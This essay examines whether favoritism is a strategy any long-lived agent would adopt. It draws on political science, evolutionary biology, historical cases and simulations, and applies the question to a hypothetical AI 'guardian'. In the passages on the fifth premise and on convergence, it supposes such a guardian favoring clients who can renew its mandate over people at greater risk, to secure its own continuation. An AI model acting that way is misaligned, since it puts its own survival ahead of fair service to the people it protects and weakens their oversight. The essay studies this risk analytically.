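# Would Any Long-Lived Agent Practise Favoritism? Coalitions, Patronage and AI Guardians

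## What favoritism is, and the argument that any lasting agent would practise it

Favoritism means giving a benefit to someone because of a tie to the giver, when an outsider had the better claim or would have done better. The tie may be kinship, friendship, a shared party or tribe, or a long history of exchanging favors. Favoritism occurs in monarchies, democracies, churches, armies and firms, and it tends to return after reformers have removed it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls this relapse repatrimonialization, the return of an impersonal institution to rule through family and followers. In a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council, he said it happens because human beings "by nature, want to favor family and friends", and in *Prospect*'s interview *Francis Fukuyama* he described a "very strong, natural pressure" to do so.

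Even if he is right about people, it remains an open question whether favoritism is specific to humans or whether any agent would acquire it if it had to keep allies, loyalty and information over long periods. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing among actions, such as a person, a firm, a government or a piece of software.

The answer matters for the idea of a guardian, a very capable artificial intelligence that people entrust with protecting humanity from catastrophe over a long period. Part of a guardian's appeal is that it has no children to enrich and no old friends to repay. That would free it from favoritism if favoritism came only from human biology. But if favoritism is a strategy for keeping support, a guardian that depends on support has the same reason to practise it as any king had, even without a family.

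### Nepotism, patronage and clientelism

Nepotism is favoritism toward relatives. The word goes back to the popes who made their nephews cardinals, a practice the papacy abolished in 1692.

Patronage is a lasting exchange in which a patron gives clients benefits that non-supporters do not get, and the clients give support in return. Political scientists often call the same exchange clientelism. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, found no generally accepted definition, but four elements that recur: a personal tie between two people (often through a chain of brokers), contingency, hierarchy and iteration. Contingency, the only element that every definition shares, means that each side delivers because the other has delivered or has credibly promised to. Iteration means that both sides expect to deal with each other again, which makes their promises credible and gives each a way to punish the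 other for cheating. This matters because a vote and a job seldom change hands at the same moment, so one side has to go first and trust the other.

Two cases that Hicken takes from Southeast Asia illustrate the role of contingency in clientelism. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra won poor rural voters with cheap health care and a debt moratorium for farmers. These policies favored some groups over others, but farmers in opposition districts still got health cards. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began to count votes by ward, roughly by apartment block, and the ruling party then tied housing services to the results. Blocks that backed the opposition could expect to come last for repairs and improvements. Only the Singaporean arrangement is clientelist, because the Thai benefits did not depend on political support.

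Some scholars reserve "patronage" for the exchange of public jobs, or for benefits that flow from public office. Trantidis, in *Clientelism*, treats "patronage" and "clientelism" as synonyms, and this broad sense suits a question that extends beyond government. He also disputes that the patron must be more powerful than the client. For example, the owner of a large media company who trades favorable coverage for state contracts may well be the stronger party. He argues that both sides choose rationally, and that clientelism is a normal part of politics that institutional reform cannot eliminate. It is uncertain how common the strict form is. *The third wave of studies on clientelism in Latin America* notes that Hicken himself, writing with Nathan in 2020, concluded from the recent literature that clearly contingent, repeated exchange appears to be very rare, and that scholars often apply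 the name to looser practices.

Patronage and favoritism overlap, but either can occur without the other. A patron may give a post to a supporter who is also the best candidate, and an uncle may give one to a nephew who does nothing for him in return. A patron practises both when he passes over a better outsider to secure support. Fukuyama gave the Carnegie Council an example from northern India, where the economist Jean Drèze found in a late-1990s survey that about half the teachers in several poor states were absent from the schools that paid them. In Fukuyama's view, the teachers held their posts as part of some politician's patronage chain, and the politician cared about their support and hardly at all about their teaching.

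### The stranger test

Favoritism differs from similar practices in that the giver would have refused the benefit to an equally or better qualified stranger for lack of a personal connection. If the stranger would have received it too, the connection made no difference. The clear cases are those in which the stranger was better qualified. Using a connection only to choose between equally qualified people is a borderline case and does little harm.

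For this test, a qualification has to mean fitness for the purpose that the benefit serves, such as winning battles or drafting judgments. If support for the giver also counted, every incompetent loyalist would pass, since an equally loyal stranger would have got the job too.

Pay for performance is not favoritism. A salesman's commission may be large, private and regular, but any stranger who sold as much would earn the same. So giving a benefit to some people and not to others isn't enough to show favoritism.

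Discrimination is harder to separate from favoritism. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes the two categories economists have traditionally used. Taste-based discrimination comes from a preference about identity. *Screening and Information-Sharing Externalities* (2020) models it as an employer's intrinsic dislike of some type of worker, so that she loses utility when she hires one. Statistical discrimination requires no such preference. The employer believes that one group is more likely to have low ability, and she judges the individual by his group because she can't observe his ability clearly. She would have no reason to do this if she had full information about him, so the stranger test should always suppose that the giver can see the stranger's merits. A taste does not disappear with information, and an uncle's affection for his nephew is arguably a taste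 of this kind. But an agent without the taste would not have the bias. The claim that a non-human agent would practise favoritism therefore has to rest on a reason that doesn't depend on either taste or ignorance.

*Favoritism* (Bramoullé and Goyal, 2016) models just that, with selfish agents who care nothing for fellow group members and know exactly who is good at what. By chance, one person, the principal, gets an economic opportunity and another becomes the expert. The opportunity yields an output of 1 with the expert's help and L, which is at most 1, with anyone else's. A favor means hiring a less productive member of one's own group over an expert outsider, which is the model's version of the stranger test. The partners bargain over the output, and if they fail to agree, the opportunity vanishes with probability q. If it survives, the candidates bid against one another for the work.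 The larger q is, the weaker a check this competition is, and when L is above ½, the expert earns q(L − ½) more than he would under open bidding.

If L = 0.8 and q = 0.5, a principal who hires the outside expert keeps 0.65 and the expert gets 0.35. If she hires a member of her own group, she keeps 0.60 and the insider gets 0.20. She loses 0.05 by doing the favor, but her group gains 0.15 overall. The expert loses 0.35, so society loses 0.20. In general, the group gains q(L − ½) from each favor, which is positive exactly when there is some friction in the bargaining (q > 0) and the insider is more than half as productive as the expert (L > ½). The principal accepts her loss because she expects favors in return, and that expectation is easier to sustain in a small group, where fewer people compete for the next favor.

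The model proves that favoritism can arise without prejudice or ignorance, but not that it usually does. It assumes that the groups exist from the start, and a principal who never expected to need a favor would have no reason to grant one. Bramoullé and Goyal also cite a 2011 study by Bandiera and colleagues in which managers on fixed wages favored workers they had social ties to, while managers whose wages depended on performance did not. Social ties alone, it seems, do not lead people to favor others when doing so would lower their own pay.

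### Four cases

A ruler who promotes his best general is rewarding merit, even if the general is his cousin, provided that an equally good stranger would have received the command. Abraham Lincoln's "political generals" were a case of favoritism. Fukuyama told the Carnegie Council that Lincoln lost early battles of the Civil War because he had given commands to incompetent men to whom he owed political favors. A better soldier without the connection would not have displaced them.

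A firm keeps a supplier it has known for ten years at a price of 102, although a newcomer offers the same part for 100. Whether this is favoritism depends on what the extra 2 buys. The firm has seen the old supplier deliver on time and knows nothing about the newcomer, so it may be paying for reliability, which is a qualification. If the newcomer could prove an equal record, perhaps with a guarantee or the testimony of other customers, the firm would pass the test by switching. It would fail if it stayed because the purchasing manager counts on favors in return. But a newcomer may have no way to build a record with the firm until the firm places an order, so a policy that passes the test in each decision can still keep better suppliers out for years.

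A judge who hires her nephew as a clerk over stronger applicants is practising nepotism. Canon 3 of the *Code of Conduct for United States Judges*, in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' copy, requires judges to make appointments "only on the basis of merit" and to avoid nepotism and favoritism. If the nephew is the best applicant, the hire passes the stranger test, but people outside the family have little reason to believe that he is the best.

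Finally, a ruler prefers a loyal incompetent to an able minister who might overthrow him. The ministry's work suffers, and an abler stranger would not have got the post, so the appointment is favoritism. It may still be a sensible choice for the ruler. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* with the first model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the argument for convergence, because the ruler's motive is survival and he need not like the man he appoints.

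### The argument in five premises

Convergence is the claim that agents with different natures and aims would all come to practise favoritism.

1. An agent that lasts needs support it cannot simply command.
2. It keeps that support with benefits that it can withhold from non-supporters.
3. Those benefits keep going to the same insiders even when outsiders would do better.
4. This holds for most final goals, and so does not depend on human motives.
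5. A guardian is such an agent.

In the first premise, "support" means anything the agent needs from others who could refuse it, such as soldiers' obedience, votes, repairs or honest reports. The words "cannot simply command" matter because an agent whose helpers were all tools, like a carpenter's hammer, would have nobody to reward. It also matters that the agent lasts. Someone who holds power for an afternoon can rely on fear or momentum, but over decades helpers die or change their minds, and rivals make them offers.

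The second premise depends on the difference between private and public goods. A private good is a benefit that the giver can withhold from those outside the coalition, like a job or a contract. A public good, such as clean air, reaches everyone, whether or not they support the leader. A leader can win gratitude by providing clean air, but he can't take it away from a supporter who deserts him. Trantidis describes the benefits that patrons hand out as "limited, rivalrous, and excludable", meaning that there are few of them, that what one client takes another cannot have, and that the patron can withhold them. How far leaders rely on such benefits may depend on how many supporters they need, which is the subject of selectorate theory.

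The third premise, that an agent stays with its old clients even when strangers offer more, turns patronage into favoritism. Without it, an agent could reward its supporters but reopen the competition every year, and able outsiders would get their turn. The premise needs a reason why an agent that cares only about results would keep a partner who produces worse ones. The known supplier suggests that the reason is what the agent has learned about its partner, while the loyal incompetent suggests that it is what the agent fears from a replacement.

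A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. One ruler may want palaces and another the relief of poverty, but both must stay in power to get them, and according to the fourth premise both will therefore end up giving favors to a circle of clients. Trantidis argues similarly that even politicians sincerely committed to public causes must put special benefits for their core supporters first. But he is writing about humans competing for office, and the premise covers many more kinds of agent. It applies the thesis of instrumental convergence to favoritism. According to that thesis, some means are useful for so many final goals that most capable agents will pursue them.

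The fifth premise extends the argument to the guardian. A guardian rationing a scarce vaccine in an epidemic might send the first doses to the engineers who run its power plant. If it does so because the plant also keeps the hospitals running, it would have given a dose to a stranger who did the same work, and it has done nothing wrong. If it puts the engineers ahead of nurses at greater risk because the engineers can vote to renew its mandate, they have become its clients. Whether a real guardian would ever be tempted to do this depends on whom it needs and for how long. A reader could accept the argument about kings, parties and firms and still reject this premise by arguing that a sufficiently powerful guardian needs nobody.

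### How strong a claim

"Convergent" can mean at least three things, and evidence that establishes one of them can fall well short of establishing another. The weakest meaning is that favoritism is useful for some goals. A single sound model or well-documented ruler is enough to show this, but the designers of a guardian learn little from it except that they need to look at the guardian's goals. A stronger meaning is that favoritism is useful for most goals under stated conditions, for example when supporters can leave and newcomers cannot prove their worth. Defending this claim requires naming the conditions and showing that the result holds when the goal changes. Bramoullé and Goyal name conditions, with their friction and their threshold of one half, but all their agents have the same goal, a larger payoff for themselves. If the conditional claim is true, designers can ask which of the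 conditions a guardian would meet and which they could remove.

On the most ambitious reading, favoritism is the default for any long-lived agent, which returns to it unless something prevents it. Snyder's review of Fukuyama's *The Origins of Political Order* (2012) describes human states in similar terms, calling patrimonialism their "universal default setting". A default allows exceptions, so one honest civil service does not refute this reading, but its defender must explain what sustains the exceptions and why the pressure toward favoritism returns when that support fails. For an AI guardian, this would be the most troubling of the three readings, because a design free of favoritism at the start would not be enough, and someone would have to keep checking the guardian for as long as it lasted.

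## The biological explanation, and what happened when family ties were removed

Fukuyama uses evolution to explain why institutions keep returning to favoritism. In a passage reproduced in *Insights from Francis Fukuyama on the Problem of Crony Capitalism*, he bases human social life on two principles, kin selection and reciprocal altruism. Kin selection is the evolution of a readiness to help relatives, and reciprocal altruism is the exchange of help between individuals who need not be related. He calls them "the default ways human beings interact" when people have no reason to follow impersonal rules, and he expects them to return whenever impersonal institutions decay. In a passage that National Review quoted, he adds that nobody has to learn them.

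States return to what the sociologist Max Weber called patrimonial rule, in which the government is an extension of the ruler's household. In P2P Foundation's *Francis Fukuyama on the Repatrimonialization of Our World*, Fukuyama traces it to conquest. The chief of a victorious band shared out land and other spoils among his warriors, who could hand them down to their descendants. Both principles already apply here, since the warriors got the land for their service and their children got it by birth.

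Modern versions need not involve relatives. Fukuyama told Prospect that the United States had closed off one route back to patrimonial rule, the handing out of government jobs to political supporters, but had opened another, in which a lobbyist makes a donation and later gets a tax break. Fukuyama counts this as a reciprocal exchange of gifts and as political decay. It has no obvious connection to genes, though, and the two principles depend on biology to very different degrees.

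### Shared genes and repeated meetings

The biologist William Hamilton worked out the logic of kin selection in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result, because the relative is likely to carry a copy of the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, this happens when rb > c, where c is the number of expected offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of variable genes they have in common by descent. r is about a half for siblings and an eighth for first cousins, according to a review of Fukuyama in The American Conservative. A gene for helping siblings can therefore spread when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, and a gene for helping first cousins only when the cousin gains more than eight times as much. A decade before Hamilton, J. B. S.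 Haldane had joked that he would give up his life for more than two brothers or eight first cousins, but not for one brother.

Suppose an official loses 2 by giving a post to a relative, and the post is worth 6 to whoever gets it. The rule favors appointing a brother, because rb is 3, which exceeds 2, but not a cousin, for whom rb is only 0.75. The better-qualified stranger who would otherwise have had the post loses 6, but his relatedness to the official is zero, so his loss doesn't count. Kin selection can thus produce favoritism that fails the stranger test, although careers and money are only a rough stand-in for offspring.

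Reciprocal altruism, which Robert Trivers proposed in 1971, explains help between individuals who are not closely related. One helps now because the other is likely to help later. According to *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents*, such cooperation can evolve if another meeting is likely enough, because each side can then base its help on what the other did before. Suppose two partners help each other at every meeting, each losing c and gaining b, and the probability that they meet again after each meeting is w. They can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings, so each can expect a net gain of (b − c)/(1 − w). A partner who takes help and gives none gets b once and then nothing, since the other stops helping. Returning help is therefore better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

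Hamilton's rule can be written as r > c/b, so the two conditions have the same form, with the probability of another meeting in place of relatedness. With the official's numbers, c = 2 and b = 6, he gains by helping an unrelated colleague if they have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again, with the roles reversed about half the time. They need to recognize each other and remember what happened last time, but neither needs genes for this.

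So about half of the "biological" explanation, the part about reciprocity, describes a strategy. Evolution may well have given humans feelings such as gratitude and resentment that make them reciprocate without calculating the benefits, and in that sense Fukuyama can call the habit natural. But an agent with no feelings or ancestors could adopt the same policy out of self-interest, as the favor-traders in Bramoullé and Goyal's model do. Reciprocity alone is not favoritism, though, because it gives an agent a reason to help anyone who will help in return, and a stranger might do that just as well.

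### Siblings, friends and strangers in the laboratory

A ruler's relatives are often also his oldest allies, so history seldom shows which tie earned them their posts. An experiment can vary the ties one at a time. *Kinship, Fractionalization and Corruption* (Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and Kimbrough, 2016) reports such an experiment, in which 849 students in Canada and Iran played a bribery game in groups of three. Player A may send money to player B, who acts as an official. B can reject the money, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favor at the expense of player C, who has no say. Each group played only once, and the instructions avoided words like "bribe".

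If A sends nothing, A and B have 100 units each and C has 160. If A sends money and B does nothing in return, A ends up with 55, B with 140 and C with 160. If B returns the favor, A gets 160, B gets 135 and C gets 55. Returning the favor costs B 5 units, or 50 cents in Vancouver, and shifts 105 units from C to A. It also leaves the three with 10 fewer units in total than if A had sent nothing. A selfish B would keep the money, and a selfish A who foresaw this would not send it. But if A is B's sibling, A's gain weighted by relatedness is 0.5 × 105 = 52.5, far more than the 5 units it costs B.

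Siblings behaved much as Hamilton's rule predicts. In the Iranian city of Urmia, 18 of 20 players offered a bribe when the official was their sibling, and 19 of 20 officials returned the favor to a sibling. When the sibling was player C, who would suffer as a result, only 1 of 20 officials was willing to return the favor. In Vancouver, all 13 players offered the bribe to a sibling, and 12 of the 13 officials returned the favor.

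Shared ethnicity had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Urmia, where the students were Azeris or Kurds, 17 of 20 offered a bribe to someone from their own group and 16 of 20 officials returned the favor. But nine of 20 officials were willing to harm a member of their own group to help a stranger. In Vancouver, where the students were of English or Chinese origin, seven of 20 offered a bribe to someone from their own group and nine of 20 officials returned the favor, about the same as among strangers. Friends in Vancouver were as corrupt as siblings, with nine of ten offering the bribe and all ten officials returning the favor.

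In a costlier version of the game, returning the favor left B with only 90 units, less than if A had never paid. If the other payoffs stay as they were, B now gives up 50 units to move 105 to A, and Hamilton's rule requires a relatedness above 0.48. Siblings, at 0.5, barely qualify, and first cousins, at 0.125, fall far short. Yet in Tehran 22 of 24 officials returned the favor to a sibling or cousin, so at least ten of the 12 paired with cousins did. Ten of 12 also returned it to a friend, but only one of 12 did so for a stranger. In Vancouver nine of 20 officials returned it to a friend. The officials in Tehran were more generous to cousins and friends than shared genes can explain, at least if units of money are a fair measure of fitness.

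Akbari and colleagues attribute this to social norms that extend the feelings that evolved for close kin to friends and distant relatives, as when people call a friend "brother". But the players may also have expected to repay each other afterwards. One father who took part with his daughter turned down her bribe and said he planned to make up her loss outside the laboratory. The researchers left him out of the sample because all the other relatives were siblings. Friends and relatives who see each other afterwards are not playing a one-shot game, so the experiment can't distinguish affection from the expectation of return.

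Genes also don't explain why friends in Tehran paid more for each other than friends in Vancouver did. Akbari and colleagues expressly do not attribute the difference to genetics, and look to marriage customs instead. About 32 percent of marriages in Iran are between relatives, against 1.5 percent in Canada. Where cousins marry, people in a clan or valley are more closely related to one another, so norms of helping one's own bring a greater benefit. Cousins in Italy needed the Church's permission to marry, so the researchers could use Vatican records to compare 101 provinces. Provinces with more cousin marriages between 1945 and 1964 had more crimes of criminal association, a proxy for corruption, in 2000–2013. The correlation was 0.55, and the link remained when the researchers controlled for the difference between north and south. They acknowledge that the causation may run the other way,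 because people who can't rely on the state have good reason to rely on their clan.

Akbari, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Kin and Ethnic Favoritism*, extended the experiment to a third country. Players favored siblings in all three, while favoritism toward friends and co-ethnics varied and was more common in societies with denser kin networks. A conceptual replication in 2025 again found that changing who was related to whom changed players' willingness to offer and return bribes. The evidence on ethnicity remains mixed. Berge, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2015), in *How Strong are Ethnic Preferences?*, ran several rounds of experiments with 1,300 people in Nairobi and found very little ethnic bias, although ethnic favoritism is a familiar complaint about African politics. Three countries and a few hundred students are a small sample, but the pattern is what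 one would expect if the tie to close kin came from biology and the other ties from norms and circumstances.

### Institutions that cut family ties

Several states and one church tried to remove the family from public service. Fukuyama discusses some of these attempts in *The Origins of Political Order*, and they are rough natural experiments on his own theory. If favoritism depends only on kinship, it should disappear where officials have no relatives to favor. If it comes back, whether it contradicts the kinship explanation depends on who benefits. Kin selection predicts favors to surviving relatives. Favors to adopted heirs are harder to classify, because adoption may imitate a family tie or reuse a real one, as when a man adopts his nephew. Only favors to unrelated followers count against a purely kin-based account.

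The Ottoman sultans built their best infantry, the janissaries, from enslaved boys. From the late fourteenth century, under a levy called the devshirme, officials took Christian boys, mostly from the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers or administrators. Janissaries could not marry before they retired. Since Islamic law forbade the enslavement of Muslims, a janissary's son, who was born a Muslim, could not enter the corps as his father had. The rule held for about two centuries. In the late sixteenth century a sultan gave in to pressure from the corps and admitted janissaries' sons, and in the seventeenth century civilians bought their way in to get the privileges. The corps grew from about 13,600 men in 1574 to 37,600 in 1609 and 135,000 in 1826. That year Mahmud II destroyed the corps, which had long been better at defending its privileges than at fighting, and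 had at least 6,000 of its members killed.

Favoritism in this case came back mainly through relatives, and not only through sons. Boys taken in the levy did not always forget their families. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, whom the Ottomans took from a Bosnian Serb family and who served as grand vizier under three sultans, helped several of his kinsmen into high office. But favoritism also arose without family ties. Sultan Bayezid II, who reigned from 1481 to 1512, was unsure of the corps' loyalty, so he began giving its command to members of his household instead of its own senior officers. He chose these men for their tie to him, though they had usually come through the palace school and proved their ability, so he may not have passed over anyone better.

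The Mamluks of Egypt provide clearer evidence. They too were bought as slaves when they were boys, at first from the steppe north of the Black Sea and later from the Caucasus, then trained and freed in Cairo. Mamluk regiments took power in 1250 and held it until the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517. Their sons, as freeborn Muslims, generally could not join the regiments, so each generation of the elite had to come from abroad. But the exclusion of sons broke down almost at once for the throne itself. Sultan Baybars, who seized the throne in 1260, passed it to his son in 1277, and descendants of the later sultan Qalawun reigned for most of the period from 1279 to 1382.

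Favoritism toward unrelated followers was there from the beginning. The revolt of 1250 broke out after a new sultan, Turanshah, gave posts to men he had brought with him and slighted his father's Mamluk officers, who killed him. Later sultans promoted the Mamluks they had bought and trained themselves, and pushed aside their predecessors' veterans, who were often more experienced. The promoted men were not the sultan's relatives, but they owed him their careers and could expect to fall with him. Mamluks thought of their master as a father and of their fellow trainees as brothers, so a defender of the biological account can argue that they may have felt toward these men what people usually feel toward family. That may be true, but it would not explain why sultans so regularly chose the men who had the most to lose if the sultan fell.

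Chinese emperors went further and staffed the inner palace with castrated men, who could not father heirs. Under the Eastern Han, the eunuchs became a political force in 92 CE, when they helped the emperor destroy the family of the empress dowager. In 135, another emperor allowed them to leave their noble titles to adopted sons. Cao Cao, the adoptive grandson of one eunuch, became the most powerful man in northern China, and his son took the throne in 220. The founder of the Ming dynasty (who reigned from 1368 to 1398) tried to keep eunuchs out of government, but they repeatedly came to dominate the court. In the 1620s, the eunuch Wei Zhongxian obtained a dukedom for his nephew and gathered a large party of officials, most of them unrelated to him. These officials were ambitious men who attached themselves to whoever controlled appointments, and some called themselves his adopted sons as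 a courtesy.

The Catholic Church forbade its clergy to marry, partly to stop priests from leaving churches and their income to their children. The Second Lateran Council declared such marriages invalid in 1139. Popes then favored their nephews, as they had perhaps done already, and by the 1340s Clement VI was making several of his relatives cardinals. The practice continued for some 550 years after the council. A nephew shares about a quarter of his uncle's variable genes, so this favoritism fits Hamilton's theory. But in 1550 Julius III made Innocenzo del Monte a cardinal. Innocenzo was a teenager of obscure birth who had been adopted by the pope's brother and had no evident qualification for the post. Contemporaries called the cardinals whom a pope had appointed his "creatures". Most of them were not his relatives, yet they tended to act as a bloc in the next conclave.

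In three of the four cases, people gave favors to unrelated followers as well as to relatives, and they may have done so in the janissary case too. This is enough to reject the view that kinship is the only source of favoritism, but it doesn't show that kinship is unnecessary, because everyone involved was human and had human feelings about fathers, brothers and friends. The selection of cases is also a problem. Historians write about the janissaries partly because the experiment failed so badly, and a fair test would include every body that banned family ties and then remained impartial. The intervals don't mean much either, since they range from a few years to two centuries and often depend on the starting point chosen.

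I think the rulers' reasons for imposing these bans are stronger evidence against the biological account. Sultans and emperors exempted themselves, and their thrones normally passed to relatives. They cut their servants off from their families so that the servants would have nobody else to depend on. The devshirme gave the sultan soldiers and officials to set against the Turkish nobility, who had land and relatives of their own. Banning nepotism among servants thus gave the master better clients, which is much easier to explain as a strategy for securing support than as a result of family feeling.

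### Simulated agents without families

Computer simulations can leave out human psychology. The best-known example is *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, which Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published in 2006. Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each has one of four colors and two rules, one for whether to help neighbors of its own color and one for whether to help neighbors of a different color. An agent can therefore help everyone, no one, only its own color or only the others. Every agent starts each round with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowers that chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. Offspring appear on an adjacent empty square and inherit their parent's color and rules, apart from rare mutations. Each agent also has a 10 percent chance of dying each round, and newcomers with random traits keep arriving.

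After 2,000 rounds, about 76 percent of the agents helped only their own color, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Nobody had programmed them to favor their own color, and the colors had no meaning. But parents pass on color and behavior together, and offspring live next to their parents, so a neighbor of the same color is quite likely to be a relative. Helping that neighbor is a crude way of following Hamilton's rule. If offspring scattered across the whole grid instead, a selfish agent would have as many helpful neighbors as a helpful agent while giving no help in return, so it would reproduce faster. The result is therefore better evidence that kin selection can work among simulated agents than that favoritism can arise without kinship.

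*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) uses a different mechanism, indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those with a good reputation and so earn a reputation that brings help from third parties rather than direct repayment. The population has 100 agents, usually divided into five subpopulations with fixed traits. Each generation plays 5,000 rounds, in each of which one agent may help another, losing 70 percent as much as the other gains. An agent's prejudice is a number from 0 to 1 by which it marks down the reputation of outsiders, and its group consists of those who share both its trait and its level of prejudice.

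For example, an agent with a reputation of 2 within its group and a prejudice of 0.5 might meet an outsider with a reputation of 3. The agent counts that reputation as 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is lower than its own. The rule that usually wins out is to help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as one's own, so the agent refuses. Its group accepts the refusal as justified, so its standing there does not suffer. Without the markdown it would have helped. In the terms of the stranger test, the outsider had the better record but was refused help because of the group boundary.

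At the end of each generation, a tenth of the agents, on average, copy another agent's strategy, and they are more likely to copy those who earned more. Each element of a copied strategy has a 1 percent chance of mutating. In the main simulation, all agents began without prejudice, but within 10,000 generations prejudice had reached high levels, and agents dealt with and learned from mainly their own group. Prejudiced agents kept what they would have given to outsiders and still received help from their own group. As they multiplied, the unprejudiced agents ended up helping outsiders who gave nothing back.

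Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents met and copied members of their own group. They measured the result by the average level of prejudice, not by the share of agents who favored their group. Three different settings gave about the same amount of cooperation, a level of around 0.7, but very different amounts of prejudice:

| Chance of dealing within the group | Chance of copying within the group | Average prejudice (0 to 1) |
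|---|---|---|
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6–0.7 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 0–0.1 | 0.5 | 0–0.1 |

Prejudice almost vanished when agents had to deal mostly with outsiders, because a bad reputation outside the group then did them more harm. It also fell when agents copied successful strategies from the whole population, and it would have been lower if helping had required less sacrifice. It spread more easily when one subpopulation was much smaller than the other. Once everyone was fully prejudiced, having more subpopulations helped reverse it only if nine meetings in ten were with outsiders. These results are evidence for the conditional version of convergence and against the idea that cooperation needs favoritism, since agents in the last row of the table cooperated about as much as those in the first.

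Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, note that favoring one's own group is not easily stable in evolution, since such a strategy tends to lose out to others. Earlier models had kept it stable by giving agents a double standard, under which helping an insider was good and helping an outsider was bad. Nakamura and Masuda found that favoritism is easier to sustain when agents share news of one another's reputations only within their group, even if no one dislikes outsiders.

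Whitaker and colleagues conclude that prejudice does not require sophisticated human thought and could arise among autonomous machines that depend on one another's help. Their simple agents did not choose favoritism, however. The simulation selected strategies by their payoff, and no agent reasoned its way to favoritism or used it to pursue a goal. The result is therefore relevant to systems that people train or copy according to how well they perform, although language models, which researchers have also tested for group bias, learn from human writing as well. It is less informative about agents that plan. The prejudiced groups in the simulation lost help that outsiders would have given them, and an agent that foresaw this loss could look for a way to trade with the outsiders instead.

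## How the number of supporters a leader needs decides who is rewarded

Unlike the agents in Whitaker and colleagues' simulation, a leader chooses whom to favor. According to the second premise of the argument for convergence, she will win support by offering benefits that she can withhold from everyone else. Whether she does so may depend on how many supporters she needs. This is the central idea of selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed to explain why some governments provide clinics and courts while others enrich a clique.

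The theory uses two numbers to describe any system of rule. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in who leads. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples. The selectorate was 197 barons and the pope when Richard I of England died in 1199. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult had a vote, so S was large, but Saddam needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own clan. Bill Clinton won 43 percent of the vote in 1992, but he needed only slightly more than his main rival's 38 percent. In Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a speaker applied the theory to all organizations, including corporations, whose shareholders have a say in who runs them.

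### Private or public goods

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the model as a game that repeats without end. In each round the leader has a budget, R. She names her coalition and spends some of the budget on private goods, which only coalition members get, and some on public goods, which everyone gets. She keeps the rest. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a rival offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition back him.

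Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 and W supporters. She can split the budget equally among them as private goods, or spend it on a public good that is worth one twentieth of the spending to each person, which is 5. If W is 5, a supporter would get 20 from private goods or 5 from the public good, so he prefers private goods. If W is 50, his share of the private goods would be only 2, so he prefers the public good. His preference switches at W = 20, where both are worth 5.

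The rest of the population has no influence on this choice. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good is worth 5,000 in total and the private goods only 100, but a leader with five supporters will choose the private goods because she doesn't need the other 995 people. If she gives her supporters jobs or contracts that others would have handled better, she is practising favoritism.

Most real policies mix public and private goods. An army protects everyone, but the government can put its supply contracts out to public bid or give them to cronies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also cite Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there made farmers sell their crops to a state board, usually below the world price, and then handed out cheap loans, seed and fertilizer. Paying a better price and giving subsidies both cost money, but a better price would have helped every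 farmer, while the government could choose who got the subsidies.

### The price of loyalty

A leader with five supporters could give each of them 20, but she can usually keep them for much less. A challenger can promise to spend the entire budget on the people who bring him to power, and he can keep that promise for one round. He can't credibly promise to retain them afterwards, because once in office he will pick the supporters who suit him best, and nobody knows yet who they will be. A defector's chance of being among them is W/S. The incumbent has already picked her favorites, so they can count on future benefits as long as they stay.

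A simplified version of the model, with private goods only and with benefits valued in proportion to their cost, gives the price of loyalty. Let m be the leader's spending per round and δ the discount factor, the weight that a supporter gives to the next round relative to this one. A supporter who stays gets m/W in every round, which is worth (m/W)/(1 − δ) in total. A defector gets R/W once and then has a W/S chance of getting m/W in every later round. That chance is worth (W/S)(m/W) × δ/(1 − δ). The leader has to make staying at least as good as defecting, and the least she can spend is

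m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

With a budget of 100 and a coalition of five, she has to spend the following amounts per round:

| Size of selectorate (S) | W/S | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 51.3 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The loyalty norm is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The lower it is, the more a supporter risks by defecting. At δ = 0.9, a larger selectorate cuts the leader's spending from 18.2 to 10.0, and each supporter's share falls from 3.6 to 2. A dictator therefore has a reason to let everyone vote and then rig the elections, since a large pool of possible replacements lets the dictator spend less on current supporters.

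Supporters' patience makes an even larger difference. Those who care about the future have more to lose by defecting, so the leader can pay them less. In this model, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put it, "patience is not a virtue". The leader's own patience doesn't lower the payment, so a patron who plans for centuries must pay clients who think only of this year as much as any other patron would.

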